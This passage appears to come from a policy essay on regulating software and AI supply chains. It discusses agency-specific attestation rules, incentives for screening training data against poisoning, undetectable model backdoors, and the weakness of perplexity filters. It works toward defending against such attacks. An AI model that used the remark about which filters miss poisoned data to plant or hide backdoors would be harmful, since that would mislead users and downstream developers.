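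A single rule can be simpler for suppliers than many different ones. In *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects the new approach to increase uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government. A company with 20 agencies as customers may now have to produce 20 kinds of evidence. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) also describes a move towards requirements that each agency tailors.

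Voluntary practices also give developers too little incentive to screen their data, because they pay for all of the screening while much of the benefit goes to others. Those others include users, who might never learn that an answer was poisoned, and developers who later train on the model's text. Buyers can't reward careful suppliers without some way to recognise them. This problem is worse for models than for ordinary software because, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved, some backdoors escape any efficient test a buyer could run.

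Legal requirements are harder to justify when nobody knows a reliable method. If a law had required every developer to filter out poisoned data in 2024, many could have complied by using a perplexity filter that misses nearly all of it. A signing requirement is easier to justify because signing costs little and any customer can check the result. For data screening, a law could require developers to report what share of planted examples their filters catch, but let them choose the filter.
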